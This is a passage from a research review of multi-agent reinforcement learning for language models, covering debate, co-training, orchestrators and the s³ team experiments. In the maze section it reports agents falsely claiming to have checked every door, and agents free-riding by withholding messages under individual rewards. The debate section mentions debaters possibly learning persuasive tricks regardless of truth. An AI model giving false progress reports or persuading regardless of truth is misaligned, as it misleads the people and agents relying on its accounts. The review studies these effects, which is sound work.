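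Several other methods are attempts at a compromise. *SRPO* (2026) notes that they differ in whether they group agents, responses, turns or whole attempts. One of them, MHGPO, trains a search team in which one agent rewrites the question as a query, another ranks the results and a third answers. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes how MHGPO passes the reward for the final answer back to the earlier roles, all of which share one set of weights.

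### Rewarding useful discussion

In a discussion, an agent can help by saying something wrong that leads its partner to the right answer. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, designed a reward that takes this into account. Several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few turns. A separately trained verifier estimates the probability that each answer is correct. With one more turn to come, an agent's reward is

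reward = (score of its own answer + γ × average score of all agents next turn) / (1 + γ)

where γ sets the weight of the future. Take γ = 1. An agent whose answer scores only 0.2, but whose idea helps the group to an average of 0.8, earns 0.5. An agent whose answer scores 0.6, but which leaves the group at 0.3, earns 0.45.

Park and colleagues trained pairs of Phi-3-mini models and tested them in groups of three. They also tested the trained models individually, to find out whether the models had learned to discuss or had just become better at mathematics. Models trained for different turns scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K when they worked alone, compared with 60.9% before training, so the gain in the group tests came from the discussion.

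The skill carried over to math. Groups trained on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, improved on GSM8K from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third. Untrained groups rose from 67.7% to 68.8% in the second turn, then fell to 64.0% in the third. Much of the final eight-point gap therefore came from untrained models changing correct answers to wrong ones during discussion. If they had stopped after two turns, the gap would have been about three points.

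Adding a bonus for moving to a correct majority view and a penalty for abandoning one modestly raised the net rate of such corrections, from 17.6% to 19.2%. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate the best 1,280 of 12,800 discussions, accuracy fell by about 11 points in both the second and third turns.

Their argument that models must train together, and not with a fixed partner, rests largely on a simplified game. Agents can contribute to a joint solution, which pays R(together) if it succeeds, or work alone. Contributing pays less in the short term. In a two-turn version, contributing is worthwhile only if

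(R(together) − R(alone)) × π ≥ R(alone) − R(contributing)

where π is the probability that the partner contributes. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, π must be at least 0.3/0.4, or 75%. In longer versions of the game, an agent whose partner contributed 50% to 70% of the time learned to avoid contributing, whereas two agents that adapted to each other contributed much more often. This explains why joint training could help, but it is weaker evidence than a language model trained with a fixed partner would be.

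### Keeping copies different

Copies of one model can become even more alike when they train on the same successful answers. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives each copy its own weights and training data. Three copies, the generators, write first answers, and three critics revise the answers after reading a summary of what the other copies wrote. The final majority answer serves as the label, so the system needs no answer key. Each generator then trains only on its own first answers that matched the majority. Each critic trains on its own successful revisions, including some in which it began with a wrong answer.

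One of the controls was a single model, fine-tuned on the debate data, whose copies then debated each other. This makes it possible to separate the benefit of debating from the benefit of training and of keeping the weights separate. After one round of fine-tuning, the MATH scores in percent were:

| Model | One untrained model | Untrained debate | One trained model debating with copies | Separately trained agents |
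|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 46.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

Without any training, the human-designed debate format accounts for between about a quarter and two thirds of the total gain. Separate weights add another two to five points. The standard errors are around two points, so no single difference is conclusive, but separate training did better for all four models on all three tasks.

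The advantage grew with repeated training. Over five rounds, Phi-3's score rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral's from 22.5% to 28.2%. A single model trained on its own debates peaked after the first round and then declined, much as R-Zero's smallest model did. Its responses also became more alike, while those of the separately trained agents stayed varied. Raising the randomness of one model's output takes less compute as a way to get variety, but it worked less well.

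Training and running six sets of weights takes a lot of computing resources, and the open models needed 120 to 240 gigabytes of graphics memory. The comparison with one model therefore uses the same debate format but not the same amount of training resources.

### Separating planning from solving

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains two agents, a planner that decides how to approach a problem and a reasoner that carries out the plan. Training alternates between them, freezing one while updating the other, so each agent learns with a stable partner.

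Wan and colleagues compared ReMA with a single model that they also trained with reinforcement learning, to write a plan and then a solution in one response. This control keeps the planning step and removes only the separation between agents. ReMA had the highest average score with each of the models they tested, both on mathematics and on judging which of two responses is better. However, ReMA used two trained copies of the model, while the control used one. Under some reward settings, ReMA's agents also reversed roles, so training may not preserve the roles that designers assign in a prompt if the reward allows another arrangement.

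Extra trainable parts can improve a system without real collaboration. In *n-Musketeers*, Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026) connected one trained model to several frozen ones through a small module that reads the frozen models' internal states. The combined system was competitive with reinforcement learning on a single model. On simpler arithmetic, a fixed preference for certain frozen models largely explained the gains. Further tests suggested that a substantial part of the improvement came from the additional trainable input rather than the details of the frozen models' reasoning.

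### Debate as a contest

The discussions in MAPoRL and multiagent finetuning are cooperative, although both papers call them debates. In a competitive debate, two agents defend opposite answers, and the one that convinces a judge wins. Researchers hope this could help people evaluate answers they cannot check themselves, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early experiment, found that training debaters through self-play made the judge more accurate. If one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the side with the right answer wins. In self-play the same model argues both sides and gets better at both, so accuracy rises only if the training helps the side with the right answer more. If the model mainly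 learned persuasive tricks that work for any answer, accuracy would fall toward 50%.

The later experiments with cooperative discussion cannot confirm this result, because they measure whether the agents reach the right answer, not whether an outsider can recognise it. The same is true of MARSHAL, whose model raised the accuracy of a debate system after being trained on games rather than on debate.

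### Models that label each other's answers

Models can also train each other without conversing. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) had two models independently answer the same mathematics problems, with each model answering each problem 12 times. A model earns a reward when its answer matches the other model's most common answer. The models share no weights, and nobody supplies the correct answers.

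Majority-vote rewards can reinforce a model's own mistakes. In a simplified analysis that treats all wrong answers as one, Yang and colleagues prove that a model trained on its own votes ends up always right on a question if its initial chance of success p is above 1/2, and always wrong if p is below 1/2. Two models that label each other both end up right if

p(first model) + p(second model) > 1

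and both wrong if the sum is below 1. Suppose one model has a 0.9 chance of success on half of the questions and 0.2 on the rest, while the other has the opposite strengths. Trained alone, each would end up right on half of the questions. Trained together, both end up right on all of them, because 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

The same condition means that a partner can do harm. If the two models' chances of answering correctly are 0.6 and 0.3, the first would reach the right answer alone, but together both settle on a wrong one. Joint training therefore helps when one model's strengths more than make up for the other's weaknesses.

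Yang and colleagues paired a Qwen model with a Llama model of similar size and gave one of them reworded versions of the questions. The average scores on seven mathematics, coding and science benchmarks were:

| Model | Untrained | Rewarded by its own majority vote | Co-RL | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
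| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL improved on the untrained models by 3.0 to 7.9 points, but a model training alone could also achieve most of that improvement. Co-RL beat the best method that used only a model's own output by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Qwen's larger gains also call for some caution because its mathematics scores rise easily under random rewards.

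Co-RL trains two models, so Yang and colleagues compared it, at a matched budget, with training both models of each pair separately, each on its own majority votes. They allowed eight attempts per test question. With the two models' votes pooled, the Co-RL pairs scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than the separately trained pairs across two text experiments and two with images. The advantage for individual models varied widely. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.9 with Co-RL and 65.6 without it, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.9 and 49.8. Most of Llama's ten-point difference came from an unusually low GSM8K score for the version trained alone.

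Gains were larger when partners agreed less. At the end of training, the partners' majority answers agreed on 80% of problems when they came from the same family, 68% when they came from different families and 60% when one also saw reworded questions. Models from different families also differed more before training. Exactly one of the two was right on about 31% of problems, compared with 23% for models from the same family or two runs of one model. Differences between partners also protected against collapse. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 with Co-RL than when they trained on their own votes, which had become increasingly wrong.

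Yang and colleagues also compared Co-RL with earlier methods on another set of seven benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 56.9, MAPoRL 58.2 and Co-RL 63.0. A single model rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers also averaged 58.2, so on this test MAPoRL's discussion training had no advantage over training a model alone.

### Changing the partners

A team that trains together may learn skills that work only with familiar teammates, as the Hanabi agents did. Motwani and colleagues tested this in MALT by replacing one trained agent with its untrained version. With a vote over three runs, the scores in percent were:

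| Untrained agents | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.50 | 81.50 | 57.25 |
| Generator | 87.00 | 78.75 | 54.25 |
| Verifier | 85.75 | 76.75 | 54.50 |
| Refiner | 86.25 | 75.50 | 55.25 |
| All three | 87.00 | 79.00 | 53.50 |

Motwani and colleagues take the drop in every column as a sign that all three agents benefit from training. But on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a team with two trained agents did no better than a team with none. This is surprising because the agents learned from data produced by their untrained versions, so they should have been able to work with untrained teammates. The small test sets may be part of the reason.

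MAPoRL's agents coped better with change. They trained in pairs and still improved in groups of three, although their new partners had had the same training. Co-RL also worked with three models in a ring, each labelling the next one's answers.

Co-RL provides the most direct evidence that a model benefits when its partner keeps learning. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.8 when it trained on labels from a fixed Qwen2.5-3B, and 57.4 when the smaller model trained alongside it, even though the smaller model was weaker throughout. A partner from another model family, Llama-3.1-8B, raised the average to 58.2.

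## Experiments that let trained teams organise themselves

The jobs in a team like MALT stay the same for every question. The verifier writes a critique even when the answer is clearly right, and it cannot pass the question to anyone else. Several research groups have trained models to make some of the decisions about how a team works, such as who should work next, how many agents a task needs or when to send a message. Each of these systems trains at least one model's weights, whereas other work keeps the models fixed and searches for a better structure around them. The systems differ mainly in how much of the organisation people still designed.

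### Training only the orchestrator

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and merges their results. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a narrower orchestrator, which reads the work so far at each step and chooses which agent goes next. The other agents are not trained. Each combines a language model with a style of reasoning, such as critique or summary, and sometimes a tool, such as a code interpreter. The work ends when the orchestrator chooses the "terminator" agent, and a majority vote merges the answers.

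Its reward combines the quality of the final answer, r, with a cost for every step. If the work ends at step T, the returns are

return at step T = r − λ × C(T)

return at an earlier step t = γ × (return at step t + 1) − λ × C(t)

where C(t) = F × log(1 + t/φ), F is the computation a step uses and φ is the maximum number of steps. Dang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and γ to 0.99. If F is 1 and φ is 4, a correct answer earns 0.93 when it takes two steps and 0.79 when it takes four.

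The average scores on four tests of arithmetic, general knowledge, software writing and sentence writing were:

| Agents in the pool | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All using Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7 | 61.5 |
| A mixture of small models | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| A mixture of large models | 68.9 | 77.3 |

Training helped considerably in two of the three cases. In the third, which used a mixture of small models, it added half a point overall and lowered the score on two of the four tests. An untrained orchestrator with that mixture did better than a trained one whose agents all used Llama-3.1-8B, so for small models, the choice of agents mattered more than training the orchestrator to direct them. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.1 on its own, but the budgets in that comparison were not matched. The orchestrator started from a 70-billion-parameter model, far larger than the agents it directed.

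As training went on, the teams used fewer tokens in almost every setting. The orchestrator relied increasingly on a few agents and more often sent work back to an agent that had already handled it. Dang and colleagues describe these compact, looping structures as emergent. The penalty for each step is enough to explain the shorter chains, but nothing in the reward specified loops, so the loops are better candidates for emergence. In one of the paper's examples, several separate chains of agents shrank to a single agent that reasoned continuously, apparently because the orchestrator had learned that the task did not need a team.

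Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes a similar approach to work that can run in parallel. Jha and colleagues describe its orchestrator as learning to send out subagents that work at the same time, which shortens the wait for a result, while the subagents themselves stay fixed. Freezing the subagents makes credit easier to assign, because any improvement during training must come from the orchestrator. It also limits the gains to what the existing pool of agents makes possible, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out about Dang and colleagues' system. Credit is harder to assign in long tasks, where one result at the end has to be traced back to many decisions. *E³-Orch* (2026) divides such tasks into milestones and assigns credit to each.

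### A chief executive that hires its own staff

Avalon-M1, which the company General Reasoning presented in October 2026, trains the whole organisation. The model has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at a time. One copy, acting as chief executive, designs the organisation, hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles and can fire them. The agents exchange messages and files, and any agent can read a teammate's entire record. All of them learn from one collective advantage.

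Jha and colleagues, who built a competing system, give several reasons for caution about Avalon-M1's results. Avalon-M1's training sums the reward over all the agents' records and penalises the chief executive for hiring fewer agents than its budget allows. A large staff is therefore not evidence that the model discovered that hiring many agents is useful. Avalon-M1's developers also report that a single agent with extended thinking recovers about three fifths of the organisation's gain when it uses the same number of tokens.

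The organisation may not explain the other two fifths either. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained the model on records produced by another model, GLM-5.2, and they do not separate the effects of the two stages. They also did not train a single agent on the same tasks, so some of the remaining gain could come from practice that would have helped a lone agent too. Because every agent can read everything its teammates have done, one well-informed agent may be doing most of the useful work.

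### Choosing the next speaker

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the team problems in *TeamGym* from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a small set of facts that are all needed, and together sufficient, to determine the answer, and divided these facts among the agents. In one problem, the agents have to calculate payroll tax, and one of the facts an agent must contribute is a payment of $5,012.

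They first measured how much splitting the facts among agents lowers the success rate of untrained models. Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, teams succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than one model that received all the facts. When the agents had to find their facts in the source documents, the success rate fell by another 19.9 points. On problems like these, a team makes sense only when one model cannot be given all the information, and much of what training can do is reduce the team's disadvantage.

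In one training experiment, the agent that is speaking either picks the next speaker or ends the discussion and makes the decision itself. The designers set this rule but left the speaking order to the agents. All the agents share one set of weights, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the only reward is GPT-5.5's score for the final decision. The test used 40 finance problems for teams of four, although the training problems from the same collection had involved only two or three agents. The average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across three training runs. The share of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, although the reward did not depend on who spoke.

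To find out whether the agents had become better at discussing or at deciding, Park and colleagues replayed discussions and swapped the model that made the final decision. The scores on problems that both versions completed were:

| Discussion held by | Untrained model decides | Trained model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agents | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| Trained agents | 56.6% | 56.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the discussion, which here includes choosing who should decide. This is unusually direct evidence that a team learned something about working together. It is less clear what the agents learned. In validation problems from one collection, wider participation led agents to share more of the necessary facts, but not in the four-agent test.

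Another experiment trained a coordinator together with the agents it questions before making a decision. On problems about commercial contracts, the coordinator questioned every agent 81% of the time before training and every time afterwards, and the average score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. This way of organising the team carried over to merger agreements, which the training had not included. The coordinator questioned every agent in all 26 of those problems, compared with 20 before training, but the score barely improved, from 5.1% to 5.6%.

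Hearing from every agent can make a team's decisions worse. In a set of tax problems, some agents had documents to read but held none of the necessary facts. When the researchers deleted those agents' messages and asked for the decision again, success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. In the finance training, every agent held a necessary fact, so the habit of letting everyone speak was useful.

### Identical agents with no assigned structure

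s³, which Jha and colleagues released in November 2026, has neither a coordinator nor turns. (It has no connection with the search agent of the same name mentioned earlier.) A team consists of copies of one model that all start at once, each with its own context and its own copy of the task. An agent can send a message to one teammate or to all of them, and it can read the messages it has received. It sees nothing else of what its teammates think or do. When a message arrives, the software adds a notice to the recipient's context, and the agent decides whether to open it. An agent that stops without calling a tool stays idle, at no cost, until the next message. Names change at random from one attempt to the next, so the agents cannot come to depend on a particular teammate.

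Every member of a team receives the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × tokens used / tokens allowed)

S is 1 if at least one agent gets the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the fraction of tokens used cannot exceed 1. A successful team that uses 40% of its tokens earns 0.90, and one that uses them all earns 0.75. A failed team earns 0 however few tokens it used, because rewarding it for using fewer would teach teams to give up early. Jha and colleagues use the team's best result instead of the sum over its members so that a team does not earn more just for being large, whereas Avalon-M1's reward uses the sum.

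The advantage comes from the group method described at the start, with whole teams in place of single responses. Eight teams attempt the same problem. Suppose two succeed, one after using 40% of its tokens and the other after using 80%, so that they earn 0.90 and 0.80. The mean reward is 0.2125 and the standard deviation about 0.369. This gives:

- for the thriftier successful team, (0.90 − 0.2125)/0.369 = +1.86
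- for the other successful team, (0.80 − 0.2125)/0.369 = +1.59
- for each failed team, (0 − 0.2125)/0.369 = −0.58

Every token a team member generates gets the team's advantage, whether it belongs to a message, a move or private reasoning. At this stage, success matters much more than saving tokens. But once all eight teams succeed, they differ only in token use. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns even small savings into large advantages, so training pushes the agents to be brief.

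### Learning to share a number

In the first of two tasks, each of four agents receives a whole number from 1 to 99, written in words, and one of them must submit all four in ascending order. Sorting the numbers is easy, but the agents also have to pass on their own, read the others and keep track of who has reported. Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for 200 updates of 256 teams each, without any example runs. They compared s³ with two other ways of training the same model. One repeatedly trained it to imitate successful teams. The other rewarded each agent individually, and only if its own list was correct.

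| Training | Success on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Individual reward | 12.5% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% |
| Team reward (s³) | 93.2% |

Imitation reinforces everything a successful team did, including pointless messages, and makes no use of failures. Comparing teams on the same problem makes better use of both successes and failures.

The records of about 51,000 teams show how the agents developed their method. Early on, about half of the teams had at least one member that never sent a message, and most of the others exchanged private messages. Agents often asked for a teammate's number without giving their own. About midway through training, they switched to broadcasts, which they repeated needlessly at first. By the end, in about 80% of the teams, every agent broadcast its number exactly once. In the first hundred updates, the few teams that already did this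 had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than teams that exchanged private messages about the same problem, so their behaviour received higher advantages.

The agents also learned to send their own number before checking for messages, and the share that checked first fell from 20% to 0.4%. This is partly because of how the software handles interruptions. Near the start of training, an agent typically wrote at least 700 words of reasoning before doing anything, which left time for a teammate's message to interrupt it. About 40% of the interrupted agents never sent their number, compared with about 12% of the others. By the end of training, agents typically wrote 65 words of reasoning before acting, and every agent sent its number before it could be interrupted.

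Teams used about a third of their tokens at the start of training and about 3% at the end. Most of the remaining failures were copying errors. In 71% of failed teams late in training, an agent had all four numbers but wrote one incorrectly.

Much of this behaviour can be called emergent, but not the broadcast itself, because the prompt told the agents to share their numbers and showed an example broadcast in which the private number was forty-two. Forty-two made up a quarter of all misstated numbers in the experiment, and no other number made up more than 4%. Sending before reading and settling on one broadcast per agent are stronger examples of emergence because the prompt asked for neither, although the token penalty gave teams a reason to avoid repetition.

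### Dividing up a search

The second task is a maze that any agent might solve alone. Every junction has three doors leading onward, and the corridors between junctions are ten moves long. The maze has 27 endpoints, one of which is the exit. A complete search can take 780 moves, usually more than an agent can make with 8,192 tokens. All agents see the doors in the same order, so agents with similar habits tend to search the same corridors.

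The main comparison is with best-of-N, which runs N independent attempts and counts a success if any of them succeeds. Jha and colleagues trained a solo agent on the same mazes, with the same number of attempts and the same tokens per agent, then ran four copies of it separately. This matches the budget for both training and use, which few team experiments do.

Both kinds of agent, using Qwen3-1.7B, first learned from example runs in smaller mazes. A script, not a model, generated these examples. The scripted explorers in the team version announced which branch they were taking, avoided branches that others had claimed and reported the ones they had finished. The solo version used the same mazes without messages. The success rates with four agents were:

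| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward and messages (s³) | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward and messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Solo agents, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| s³ without example runs | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Solo agents without example runs, best of four | 12.0% | 15.1% |

The s³ team did 9.4 points better than the four solo agents, but the difference is no longer statistically significant once Jha and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the team's lead of 7.3 points remains significant after the correction.

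Performance fell 19 points when the messages were removed, but this drop overstates the value of communication. These agents had learned from explorers that could communicate, and without messages they tended to crowd through the first door. They succeeded much less often when the exit was behind the third. Solo agents spread almost evenly across the three doors by chance. The finding that s³ nearly halved repeated exploration has the same weakness, because it also comes from a comparison with the team without messages.

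Most of the skill came from the example runs, and reinforcement learning added less than five points. Without the examples, the team did no better than solo agents. In 84% of the early attempts nobody sent a message, and many of the messages agents did send were false, such as an announcement that all the doors had been checked. With the examples, agents kept using the script's two kinds of message, the claim and the report, almost unchanged throughout training. The prompt also told agents to say which part they were investigating so that others could avoid it. The division of the search was therefore not emergent under the definition used here.

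It was not especially reliable either. All four agents announced a branch before reading anything, so 40% of their opening claims duplicated a teammate's. After reading a claim at the same junction, an agent chose a different door only 58% of the time. When an agent declared a branch empty after seeing at most half of it, the exit was in that branch 13% of the time. In most of these false reports, the agent said it had checked every door. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

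### Why individual rewards caused silence in only one task

With an individual reward, an agent in the number task gains nothing by sending its number, which helps only its teammates to complete their lists, but it gains a lot if they send theirs. As training continued, the share of agents that read before sending rose to 48%, and many stopped sending altogether. Late in training, agents that never sent a message got their own lists right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. But teams with a silent agent succeeded about six percentage points less often. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each player does better by letting the others contribute.

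The experiment makes the dilemma slightly worse by calculating each agent's advantage relative to the average reward of all 32 agents that attempted the problem, including its teammates. Helping a teammate succeed therefore raises the average that the helper has to beat. A team reward removes the conflict because an agent earns the same whichever member submits the correct list.

The agents' written reasoning shows no sign of a deliberate plan to free-ride. Agents that never sent a message mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% they wrote that they intended to send their number. Many were about to send it when a teammate's message interrupted them and they started reading instead. Training seems to have reinforced this lapse because it happened to be rewarded.

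In the maze, individual rewards did no harm. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit alone, so its teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. This explains well why an agent would read messages, but less well why it would send them. The attempt ends as soon as one agent finds the exit, so at most one member of each team earns a reward, and telling teammates about a dead end helps them compete for it.

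Two other differences probably matter. Announcing a branch tends to keep teammates out of it, which benefits the agent that announces it, whereas revealing a number in the other task brings the sender no such benefit. The maze agents had also learned to send messages from the example runs, and reinforcement learning changed their habits very little. Jha and colleagues did not train agents on individual rewards without the examples, so the experiment cannot show whether selfish agents would have learned to share their findings from those rewards alone.

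### More agents than in training

Jha and colleagues trained every team with four agents and then tested the same models in teams of up to sixteen. In the number task with eight agents, s³ still solved about 55% of the problems, while imitation solved about 2%. The paper's claim that s³ solves over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative comes from this comparison, and the ratio is so large mainly because the alternative solved almost none. With twelve agents, s³ led both alternatives by about 18 points, and with sixteen all the methods did poorly. Success fell as the team grew, as the formula for pooling tasks predicts if the chance of a mistake in each transfer stays about the same.

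In the maze, the advantage of the s³ team over the same number of solo agents changed as follows:

| Agents | Difference in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

Communication helped only in the middle of this range. With eight agents, independent search succeeded so often that there was little left to improve. An s³ agent working alone did 8.3 points worse than one trained alone, so training for teamwork seems to have reduced its individual ability somewhat. In practice, communication can let a smaller team do the work of a larger one. Four communicating agents nearly matched six independent ones, and six communicating agents nearly matched eight independent ones. A harder maze, in which eight independent agents still failed often, would better test whether the advantage lasts in large teams.

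### A second run of the number task

Later in November 2026, the open-source AI company Hugging Face published a version of the number task that other developers can run. Its guide, *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), puts the cost at about $50 for five hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Four agents again share Qwen3-0.6B and a team reward, with a penalty for the tokens they use. The Japanese site oaoage reports in *TRL* (2026) that, over 75 updates, average success rose from 6.6% in the first five to 82.3% in the last five. The trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems. Another run with Hugging Face's own training software reached 60.9% on new problems after 50 updates.

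Tokens per attempt fell by 37%, from about 13,000 to 8,000. After nearly three times as many updates, the original s³ teams used only about 1,100, as calculated from their reported efficiency. Hugging Face's agents had probably learned to deliver their numbers, but not yet concisely.

Hugging Face also compared training a team with giving an untrained team more attempts. With eight attempts at each problem, counting only the best, the untrained team succeeded 37.5% of the time and used about 103,000 tokens. The trained team's success rate was more than twice as high with one attempt and about a thirteenth of the tokens. This comparison leaves out the resources used for training, and it doesn't test whether a team does better than a single agent. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), reports that later parts of the series will compare teams with single agents,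 on the same budget, using tasks that one agent can do alone.

### What people still supplied

s³ leaves more of the organisation to its agents than any of the other systems here, but its designers still made many of the decisions. They wrote the message tools and the notices that interrupt an agent's work. They also split the agents' writing into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens so that a slow agent could not hold up the rest. The prompts gave advice on what was worth telling a teammate, and in the maze the scripted explorers demonstrated a complete method of dividing the work.

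Jha and colleagues say that a team should learn to create a central coordinator if that is the best way to solve a task, but their tasks gave agents little reason to do so. In the number task the agents became more alike, and by the end they all sent about the same number of messages. The experiments show that agents can learn an efficient routine as equals, but not whether they could develop a hierarchy or lasting specialist roles without a designer's help.

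The evidence also covers only two tasks and two small models, with one training run for each condition. The reported error ranges come from repeating the evaluation with six seeds, so they don't show how much the result might change if the model were trained again. That variation can be large, as it was in He and colleagues' experiments with social games. Hugging Face's results make it unlikely that success in the number task was a fluke, but the maze experiment, where the team had to beat independent agents on an equal budget, has not been repeated in this way.

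## Comparisons of untrained teams with a single model on the same budget

Training makes it harder to measure what a team adds, because the weights and the organisation can both improve. Other researchers run several copies of an existing model without further training, let them communicate, and compare the result with what the model achieves alone. Training cannot explain any difference, but the extra computation used by the team still can.

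### Fair controls

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gets it right 60% of the time. Five copies that never communicate produce at least one right answer 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99. A majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. If five communicating copies also score 68%, they beat the single model by eight points, but the conversation added nothing to what voting alone achieves.

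Researchers use three main controls to avoid this mistake:

- Best-of-N, the control in the s³ maze experiment, counts any success among N independent attempts. It is a realistic rival when a program can recognise the right answer, and otherwise an upper limit on what picking among the attempts could achieve.
- A majority vote among N independent answers needs no verifier, but the answers must be easy to compare.
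- A longer allowance gives one model all the tokens or actions that the team would have used.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of different models with a "routing oracle", a stricter variant of best-of-N that always picks a correct answer if any member found one alone.

There is a theoretical reason to take the longer allowance seriously. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents and teams on questions that require several linked facts. Let C be everything a single model has in its context, M a message that an agent writes from C, and Y the correct answer. Then

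I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any, so a single model that makes the best possible use of C does at least as well as a team that works from M. Real models may overlook facts in a long context, however, and a short message can draw attention to them. The inequality also does not cover agents that go out and collect information the single model never had.

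"The same budget" can mean the same number of model calls, tokens, actions or hours, and a team can beat a single model when they are matched on one of these but lose when they are matched on another.

### Debate as a way of sharing answers

In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced a debate procedure that many later systems build on. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooperative discussion much like MAPoRL's, in which copies of a model each answer independently and then revise after reading the others' answers. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer.

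When three copies of a model each answer a question and then revise once, they use six model calls. A comparison on the same budget would have one model answer six times independently and take a vote, but papers introducing new debate methods often compared them with a single direct answer.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that most of the benefit comes from the vote. In their mathematical model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent it heard give that answer, including itself.

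Take five identical agents that hear one another, each starting with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6. If c of the five answer correctly, every agent's new belief in the right answer is

(3 + c)/(5 + 5)

If all five are right, this rises to 0.8, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. On average three are right, which gives (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, the same as at the start. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Discussion can move a particular group toward or away from the truth, but the expected belief stays the same.

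In this example, a vote is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion and 66.7% of the time after one round, when the agents vote on their revised answers. By then all five agents have seen the same sample of answers, so their mistakes coincide more often and voting corrects fewer of them.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that agents update by counting answers and ignoring arguments, so a careful proof influences them no more than a guess does. The model therefore excludes agents that can recognise a good argument, which is the kind that advocates of debate hope for. The theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears. Identical agents that all hear one another satisfy this condition, and Choi and colleagues prove a related result about the group's collective belief when agents differ.

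### Voting compared with talking

Choi and colleagues tested their prediction with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| All agents read one another, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
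| All agents read one another, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Each agent reads only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| A central agent merges the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The vote performed better with far less computation. It needs five responses, whereas five agents that each answer and then revise twice write 15.

For Qwen, though, the whole gap comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of open discussion scored 76%. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, the two methods were about equal. After a third round of discussion, the arithmetic score had fallen to 67%, below the 81% of a single agent. This drop is worse than the theory predicts, since expected belief should not fall. For Llama, the vote still led when arithmetic was left out.

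With a larger Qwen model, voting also matched or slightly beat the best debate on two benchmarks. Debate did a little better than voting on medical questions when the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), another comparison of open-weight models, found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because its wins and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out.

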